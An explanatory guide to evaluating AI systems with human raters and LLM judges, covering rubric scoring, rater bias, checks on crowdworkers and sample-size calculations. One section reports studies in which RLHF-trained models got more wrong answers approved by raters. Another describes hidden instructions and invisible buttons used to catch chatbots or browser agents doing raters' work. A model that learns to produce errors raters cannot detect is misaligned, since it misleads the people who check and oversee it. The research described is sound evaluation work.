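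Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the answer is scored using these made-up criteria. Telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, asking about other symptoms earns 5, and suggesting a wait until morning loses 6. An answer that recommends an ambulance and asks about symptoms scores 15/15 = 1. An answer that recommends an ambulance but says waiting until morning would also be fine scores (10 − 6)/15 ≈ 0.27.

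OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Always choosing "met" would match the physicians 77% of the time but give a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports scores of 0.672 for physicians measured against each other and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a small open model.

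These results support using a judge in place of one more physician, but only for the 34 general criteria that OpenAI tested, which apply to many conversations. OpenAI did not test the specific criteria, which are each written for a single conversation. A judge can behave differently on the two kinds. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones, so scores from different judges are not comparable, even if both judges did well in OpenAI's test.

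A more basic weakness is that a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error that nobody anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, then scored both versions. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Doctors and other clinical reviewers examined a sample and judged, in 80% of their reviews, that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

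The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, meaning the error had not changed the score. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 60% of pairs if ties count as half, where chance would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, although clinicians agreed they were serious. A criterion may name the drug an answer must recommend but not the dose, so an answer with a hundredfold overdose can still meet it.

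Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results. In 380 pairs where the criteria had produced a tie, this flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. Criteria and fact-checking together can catch more errors than either alone, but experts still need to read some answers without a checklist to find the errors that both miss.

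Experts can save time by letting a model draft the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. GPT-5.5 proposed changes with citations, and a specialist accepted, edited or rejected each one. The specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposed criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians, who did not know where each criterion came from, found no problem with 93.6% of the resulting criteria. This is good evidence that the accepted drafts were sound, although reviewers who start from a draft may not notice what it lacks.

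Their study also shows why criteria need to fit the users. After translation alone, some criteria still relied on foreign guidelines, medicines or emergency services. For the criteria that the physicians had changed, the judge's verdicts differed between the translated and adapted versions 17.7% of the time. Grading the same answers twice changed 7.3% of verdicts, so chance explains only part of the difference.

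### Whether people complete a real task

A trial with users is the most direct way to find out whether a system helps. The evaluators randomly assign people to version A, version B or their usual method, give everyone the same tasks, and record who succeeds. For an expenses assistant, a task might be to submit a claim that the finance department accepts. The evaluators should define success before the trial and check the results themselves, because users may be satisfied with a wrong answer. Nobody should do the same task with both versions, since they would remember the solution.

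Such trials can reveal failures that no reader of the output would notice. For example, Bean and colleagues found that members of the public did no better at medical decisions with a chatbot than without one. Trials take much longer than rating, and a success rate does not show why people failed, though recordings of the sessions can help. The result also depends on the tasks, so a trial of easy tasks may show no difference between versions that differ greatly on hard ones.

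### Letting a machine mark errors first

Raters spend much of their time looking for errors, so researchers have tried using a model to mark suspected errors in advance. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this approach, called ESA-AI, on English–German translations. GPT-4 marked errors, then professional translators corrected the marks and gave the final scores.

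The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but that figure overstates the saving because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks. The time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Riley and colleagues found similarly small savings of 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan calculated that skipping segments in which GPT-4 found no errors would cut the work by up to 24% and change the order of only one pair of systems.

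Machine marks may improve the ratings even when they save little time. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, raters who started from machine marks agreed more closely with carefully reviewed human annotations than raters who started without them. With ESA-AI, the correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, though some of that increase may come from both raters seeing the same suggestions.

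Raters who are shown existing error marks may simply approve them. Riley and colleagues tested for this by adding false error marks to text in which none of three earlier raters had found a fault. Raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most raters kept a smaller share than that, but one kept 79%. All of them were professionals who did this work regularly. The ESA-AI trial tested whether raters would miss nonsense that GPT-4 had left unmarked. Raters with AI help highlighted it more often than raters without (71% against 56%), but they were less likely to give the version containing it a lower score (76% against 86%).

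Suggestions can do more harm when the right label is a matter of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers graded LLMs against these assisted labels, the LLMs appeared significantly more accurate than they did against independent labels.

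Dietz (2026), in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, calls uncritical approval of an LLM judge's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". If developers then use the approved labels to improve the judge, its mistakes appear to have been confirmed by humans. Dietz also sees a problem with unaided rating, because reducing a long answer to one number is hard and raters overlook things. Dietz instead proposes that experts decide which facts an answer should contain and an LLM check for them. This avoids anchoring experts to the judge's verdict, but like HealthBench it can miss errors that nobody listed.

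A team can reasonably use a model's error marks to help raters compare systems, provided that the model is unrelated to those systems. In the ESA-AI trial, GPT-4 marked the errors and a GPT-4 translation system came first, which the researchers treat as a possible bias. An automatic judge's marks are unsuitable for helping raters produce labels that will later test that judge, because the test would partly measure the judge's agreement with itself. For other uses, the team can give some raters a random share of the outputs without marks and compare the scores with and without them.

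### A written-out task for the assistant

Suppose a team is deciding whether to replace version A of its assistant with version B. It wants to release B only if raters generally prefer B's answers and B does not give more harmful ones. The team therefore needs raters to compare the two versions' answers and also score each answer. The instruction sheet below and all the numbers in this example are invented.

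> Read the user's request, any earlier messages or files, and both answers before you start. Highlight anything in either answer that is false, unsafe or fails to do what the user asked. Look up facts you are unsure of, but do not ask a chatbot. Then score each answer separately from 1 to 5. Give a 5 if the user could rely on the answer as it is, a 4 if it has a small flaw but the user would still get what they need, a 3 if it is partly useful but the user would have to correct it or ask again, a 2 if it contains little that the user could use, and a 1 if it could mislead or harm the user, who would be better off without it. Next, decide which answer you would rather have received if you were the user, and choose "left", "right" or "no real difference". Do not prefer an answer just because it is longer or sounds more confident. If you do not know enough to score an answer, or something is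 missing from the screen, choose "cannot judge" and say why.

Words such as "good" and "fair" mean different things to different people, so the scale describes what would happen to the user. Raters mark errors before they score, as in ESA, so that they don't give a fluent answer a high score before checking it. They score both answers before choosing between them, so the team can distinguish a choice between two excellent answers from a choice between two bad ones.

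The software hides the version names, randomises which answer appears on the left, and displays both answers in the same font and layout. The team removes any text in which a version identifies itself. Because every rater sees both versions for each request, a strict rater lowers both scores instead of only one. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free tool for running such evaluations, which supports side-by-side display, tutorials and a comment box. The tool shows results only when the organiser asks for them, to discourage decisions before the evaluation is finished.

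"Cannot judge" is different from "no real difference", so the team should not count it as a tie. The team should report how often raters chose "cannot judge" for each version. If they chose it mostly for tax questions, those questions need raters who know about tax. If they chose it more often for version B, B's answers may be harder to check, and leaving those answers out could make B look better than it is.

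Before the main round, three raters try the task on 30 pairs of answers. The team times them, reads their comments and discusses every answer whose scores differ by two points or more. For example, one rater may have given a 2 to a correct answer that ignored the requested format, while another gave it a 4. The team then decides how much format matters and adds an example to the instruction sheet. Such changes are normal because people often discover what they care about only after grading some outputs. Dietz, citing earlier research, calls this "criteria drift". The team tests the revised sheet on new pairs, discards the pilot scores and keeps the wording fixed for the main round so that early and late scores are comparable.

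## Choosing raters and checking their work

Clear instructions help only with errors that raters can notice. Raters can miss a mistake because it is worded confidently or because they lack time or knowledge. Two groups of raters can also each score the same outputs consistently but disagree almost completely with each other.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people find in it. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in each answer, looking facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

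| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages could be off by roughly 10 points, which is too little to explain a gap of 22 points.

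The crowdworkers were reading the answers, so inattention does not explain the factual errors they missed either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a proper answer alongside one written for a different request, and they rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer is off topic. A single overall score hides factual errors even more, because a refusal lowered raters' scores far more than a false statement did.

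The models in that study are old, but the habit seems to persist. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators sometimes missed factual errors while rewarding fluency, length and apparent completeness.

### Answers trained to win approval

If raters approve answers with errors they cannot detect, a model trained on their approval may learn to make more such errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually stands in for the human raters.

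Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from small models before and after such training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program, which they could run on their own tests. Training the models raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 points but hardly improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in the other. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The students wrote only a few simple tests, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them.

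Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that scored the answers during training was not given the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with complete passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human ratings.

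The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. It is stronger evidence about raters, who accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even though they had the full passage. They had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about fifteen minutes at a normal pace, so they could only skim.

### Bugs found by people, by a model and by both

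More time helps, but it does not guarantee that people will find the errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each code review. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew which bugs there were to find.

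CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, and ordinary ChatGPT both found many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. Both models also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review found more problems than unaided contractors and about as many as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms than the model.

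OpenAI also used CriticGPT to re-examine ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its criticism, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism, the figure was 6%. The difference cannot be attributed to the criticism alone, because the first group contained only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

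### Different mistakes

Later studies suggest that people remain useful even where a model is more accurate overall, because the two make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with web search reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

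*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. Panels of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. The researchers chose datasets because models found them hard, so people would probably add less on easier material.

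Raters lost much of this advantage in a condition where they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The conditions also differed in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the help alone. Still, a team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this drop on the questions where it most needed people.

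Raters can record their own judgement before they see any help. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters labeled two responses and explained their choice before the software showed them an AI comparison. They could then revise their labels. If a team keeps both versions of the labels, it can count how many mistakes the AI corrected and how many it introduced.

### Two panels and the same summaries

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, made by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Most datasets merge their raters' scores, but SummEval published the two panels' scores separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared both sets of scores with those of one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives Pearson correlations, using each panel's average score.

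| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge looks fairly good or useless depending on which panel it is compared with. A better judge would not close the gap between the panels. Across six judge models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

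The usual response to odd ratings is to check their reliability, meaning how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the scores. If two single raters correlate at R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.56 among the experts. The formula gives 0.83 for five crowdworkers and 0.79 for three experts, so both panels pass.

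Raters can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If five people all scored summaries by how interesting the news story was, they would agree closely, but their scores would be useless for judging which system summarises best. Narayanan found a pattern partly like this among crowdworkers. The system that wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34% in the experts' scores. The article explained 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, against about 6% expected by chance.

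Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unexplained. Summary length does not explain it, as length had almost no correlation with their scores. One possible explanation is a clerical error in the published data that attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The crowdworkers would then still agree with each other, but the differences between systems would disappear. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but Narayanan's checks on agreement would not reveal one.

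The panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers scored the summaries once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The experts scored them twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round. The comparison shows that the two panels are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that expertise caused the difference or that the experts were right.

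A team can test whether its raters notice the differences it cares about by including some outputs from a system known to be much worse. If the raters do not score those outputs lower, their ratings cannot help the team choose between two good systems, no matter how well the raters agree with each other.

### Crowdworkers and experts on other tasks

Translation researchers found a similar split five years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in WMT translations that crowdworkers had already scored. Narayanan notes that the two sets of ratings ranked the systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ratings better than the crowdworkers' ratings did. Here too, the two groups followed different procedures.

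*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares LLMs and 165 American crowdworkers with the human coders of earlier research. LLMs agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often. The study used texts on which LLMs had agreed most or least with each other, so its exact figures may not apply to an ordinary sample.

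Crowdworkers are still a reasonable choice for faults that any careful reader can see. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Adding crowdworkers will not help with facts that take specialist knowledge to check if none of them has that knowledge.

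Experts have limits too. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks, and some knew too little about AI to write evaluation criteria easily. The team ended up combining the experts' judgements with those of the developers and an LLM judge. The study covered only one small team, but fatigue is a good reason to save experts for outputs that need their knowledge and to keep their sessions short.

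### Users' votes

Users know what they wanted from an answer, which neither crowdworkers nor experts can know for certain. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects users' votes on a large scale. Visitors write their own requests, so the test covers far more subjects than a fixed set of questions. The models stay anonymous until the vote, so visitors cannot favor one for its famous name.

However, few visitors are likely to check a long answer for factual errors, so the confident wording that misled paid crowdworkers could mislead them too. Visitors also choose themselves and their questions, and both may differ from a particular product's users and what they ask. To try to correct one distortion, the site has statistically adjusted its rankings for the length and formatting of answers. It also publishes separate rankings for some kinds of request, such as hard prompts and creative writing.

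Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, described a more serious problem. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores had a typical random error of 10 points (an invented figure), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. A company with more data can tune its models more closely to what voters like. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

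When users know which model they are using, their expectations affect their ratings. In an experiment by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked on three tasks with one of six models. A web page described the model accurately, or as a better or worse one from the same company. Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work.

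Morabito and colleagues extend this conclusion to public leaderboards. It applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up buttons inside a product than to Arena, whose voters do not know the models' names. If a company announces a major upgrade and then asks users whether the assistant has improved, their answers partly reflect the announcement.

### Checks before and during the rating

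The first check is a qualification test. Schroeder and colleagues took their test questions from quotations on which earlier raters had agreed very closely. Such questions test whether raters understand the labels, but not whether they can catch a subtle mistake. A test for rating an assistant's answers should therefore include confidently worded answers with a known error, as well as some correct answers so that a rater who flags everything fails.

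Raters then go through a training round, where they practise on outputs with known faults and learn what they missed. Wen and colleagues used practice examples to teach raters the software and monitored their error rates to check their skills. *PrivacyAlign* ran three small trials with five raters each, then simplified the instructions, shortened the assignments and added a warning that appeared when a rater's answers contradicted each other.

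During the main round, hidden repeats show whether a rater gives the same item the same label twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, included ten repeats for one annotator, who labeled all ten the same way both times. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because someone who changes a quarter of their labels would still pass the test about 6% of the time. With twenty repeats, they would pass 0.3% of the time. A rater can also be consistently wrong, so the team should mix in some outputs with known errors.

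Attention checks catch raters who are not reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three in every set of 30 posts, each telling the rater which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two. An evaluation team should set such a rule in advance, because otherwise the team may be tempted to exclude raters whose opinions it dislikes.

Time logs help identify other careless raters. Someone who scores a 600-word answer after 20 seconds cannot have read it all, since that takes more than two minutes at 250 words a minute. But a long time doesn't prove that the rater was careful, because they may have left the page open while doing something else.

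Finally, the team reviews disagreements. *PrivacyAlign* collected at least three labels for each item in its test set and added more when there was no clear majority. A majority can be wrong about a factual error, because the one rater who objects may be the only one who looked it up, so the team should read that rater's reason before outvoting them. If raters discuss a case and change their labels, the team should keep the original labels, because agreement reached in discussion is not independent evidence.

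### Raters who paste in a chatbot's answers

If a rater asks a chatbot for the answer, the label comes from an LLM and cannot serve as an independent check on an LLM judge.

Crowdworkers submit LLM-written answers often enough that most teams should plan for it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that an LLM had written. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't show what share of crowdworkers submit such answers. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

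Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how many participants use an LLM to answer surveys. In July and August 2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms and recorded what people copied, pasted and typed. They flagged participants who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using an LLM.

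Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk for suspected LLM use. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true figure for Prolific could be from about 3% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or that one person ran several accounts. Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used an LLM, and a survey with open questions may attract more pasted answers than a rating task.

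Their results show which checks work:

- Copy and paste records were the most useful signal. Together with participants' own admissions, they flagged every response that the researchers suspected after examining all the data by hand.
- Unusually short completion times did not identify LLM users. The suspected users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference could be chance. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed LLM answers, 28 had treated fast completion as a sign.
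- Open questions worked better than expected. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".
- A request not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received one were flagged, compared with 4 of 50 without it, but this difference could also be chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected LLM use to roughly 28% or more, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

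In a rating task, people mostly click, so a rater can ask a chatbot for a verdict without pasting anything back. Copying text out of the page is therefore a more useful signal than pasting, and *Whose Assessment of Distress?* recorded it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) caught an annotator using an LLM in a pilot and then added white text to the white instructions page. Raters would not see the text, but a chatbot would receive it as an instruction if a rater pasted the whole task into it.

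Browser agents, which can fill in a page without copying, need other checks. Xu and Malkin saw no such agents in their 2025 survey. In their own tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer a survey meant for people, so a team can ask on the page whether an AI is answering. Morabito and colleagues also used buttons that people could not see but an agent might press. None of these signals is proof, so a person should review flagged raters before the team discards their work.

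### Repeating a human evaluation

Even a carefully checked evaluation may give a different result when someone else repeats it. The ReproHum project brought research groups together to repeat published human evaluations of language systems, but suitable studies were hard to find. Belz and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even after they contacted the authors. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made an exact repeat questionable.

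The project therefore changed its plan. It would correct and standardise each experiment, rather than copy it with its flaws, and then have two groups repeat it. This would show whether two careful groups get the same result, but not whether the original result was right. If the new result differs from the old one, the cause may be the raters, chance or the corrections themselves.

To let others repeat an evaluation, a team should save the outputs exactly as raters saw them, with the inputs, the instructions and screenshots of the rating page. It should also record how it recruited, tested and trained the raters, what it paid them, how it assigned and ordered the outputs, and whether raters saw AI suggestions or each other's scores. Finally, it should record which raters or labels it excluded and under what rule, and how it turned the remaining labels into a final score.

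The individual labels, each with an anonymous code for the rater, are the most important data to publish. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test judges and found that only SummEval allowed a comparison of two panels on single outputs. One widely used copy of SummEval contains only average scores, so nobody could find the split between experts and crowdworkers from it. Two other datasets include only the three labels that agree best out of as many as five, which makes their raters look more consistent than they were. Labels also need to stay accessible. By August 2026, the original SummEval download required a login, and Narayanan had to use a copy that another research group had kept.

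## How many outputs and ratings are needed

Even careful raters cannot settle a comparison if they judge too few outputs. Suppose people prefer version B of the assistant in 60% of pairs. The team sees only the share in its sample, which for 100 pairs could easily be 54% or 66%. To avoid being misled by luck, researchers usually call a result significant only if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when people had no preference. With 100 pairs, B must win about 60 to pass that test, so even with a true share of 60% it will pass only about half the time.

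Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Here it is about 50%, so the team would fail to detect that B is better about half the time. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

### The calculation for the assistant

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for testing a percentage. If "no preference" means 50%, the number of pairs needed is

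n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the true share of pairs in which people prefer B. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194. The shares in the table are invented, but the numbers of pairs follow from the formula.

| True share preferring B | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
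|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Halving B's lead over an even split, from 10 points to 5, roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. In the formula, the numerator hardly changes, the denominator halves, and the result is squared. This is because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many.

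The team therefore has to decide how large a difference it wants to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In Lee's example, version B wins 56% of 50 pilot pairs, so the main study would need about 731 judgements for 90% power. But 50 pairs are too few to rely on, because the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 judgements would be enough, and at 50% there would be nothing to detect. Choosing the smallest preference that would change the team's decision is safer. If the team would replace version A only when B wins at least 55% of the time, it needs 783 pairs, though automatic scores may reduce that number.

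The 783 pairs count only those in which the rater chose a side. If raters answer "no real difference" 20% of the time (another invented figure), the team must show them about 979 pairs.

The team also wants to know whether B gives more harmful answers, and 783 pairs may be too few for that. If raters find no harmful answers among 783 from B, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. The team would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, assuming that A and B fail on unrelated requests. For rare harms, adding a separate set of risky requests is more practical.

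### Published evaluations are often too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons based on people's ratings of outputs on a scale, taken from 41 papers at a leading language-technology conference in 2019. People rated 100 outputs or fewer in 69% of the experiments, and more than 200 in only 18%. Most experiments collected three ratings per output.

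The true power of those studies depends on the true differences between the systems, which are unknown, so Card and colleagues simulated similar studies, using several large datasets to estimate how much outputs and raters vary. With the variation they found in most of the datasets, 100 outputs and three raters gave less than 80% power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required ten or more ratings for each of 100 outputs.

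Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If people prefer B in 55% of pairs, a study of 100 pairs will give a significant result only about one time in six. B must win about 60 pairs to be significantly ahead, so a study that finds this will report at least twice B's true lead. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly these exaggerated ones.

Practice does not seem to have improved much. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by models. Very few used a power calculation to choose the sample size, although the calculation takes a few minutes, and very few reported how certain their results were. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether medical LLM judges favour their own answers, is a good example of doing the calculation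 in advance. It calculated that about 114 observations would detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, and it used 620 questions in its main setting.

The number of judgements a preference study needs varies widely with the systems being compared. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties. In the median pair, voters chose the better model about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough for 90% power. In six pairs, the better model won at most 60% of the votes, and the median number of votes needed was 506. On a similar site for code, 41% of the comparisons were that close. Two successive versions of one assistant will probably resemble these close pairs more than the median pair, because they share most of their training.

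Lee also proves that if a small preference is spread evenly over all kinds of request, no way of choosing which requests to rate does much better than sampling them in proportion. Lee recommends a curated set of questions when money is short, arguing that it produces clearer preferences. The evidence for this is mixed. Preferences varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a curated set, than on Chatbot Arena, but the median winner's lead was also slightly smaller.

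### More outputs or more raters

The 783 pairs of answers in the calculation each respond to a different request, and each pair is judged once. Three raters who each judge the same 261 pairs also produce 783 judgements, but these contain less information because people who read the same two answers tend to make the same choice.

If N is the number of requests and K the number of raters per request, the variance of the average result is

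(V + W/K) / N

V measures how much people's preference for B varies between requests, and W measures how much raters disagree about the same request. Adding requests reduces the error from both, while adding raters per request reduces only the error from disagreement. The table applies this to detecting a 55% preference with 80% power, assuming that two raters agree with a kappa of 0.3, an invented but realistic figure.

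| Raters per request | Requests needed | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 418 | 1,254 |
| 5 | 345 | 1,725 |
| 10 | 290 | 2,900 |

With fewer than about 235 requests, no number of raters would be enough. A team that wants to know which version people prefer on average should therefore spend most of its budget on new requests. It still needs several raters on perhaps 100 of those requests to measure how well raters agree. Using several raters on every request makes more sense when suitable requests are scarce.

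The number of outputs and ratings needed changes when the team wants to know how opinions are distributed. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two systems that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. System A gave each label as often as people did, while System B's labels included 30% random noise. They varied the number of texts and the number of labels per text to find the smallest total number of labels that showed A to be significantly better.

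They scored the systems in several ways. Accuracy is the share of texts on which a system's most common label matches people's most common label. Total variation compares the proportions of every label given by the system and by people, so it distinguishes a text that 55% of people call toxic from one that 95% call toxic.

| Texts | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per text | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per text |
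|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comments (toxicity) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot conversations (safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Posts rated in 21 countries (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs (point of view) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs (job changes) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

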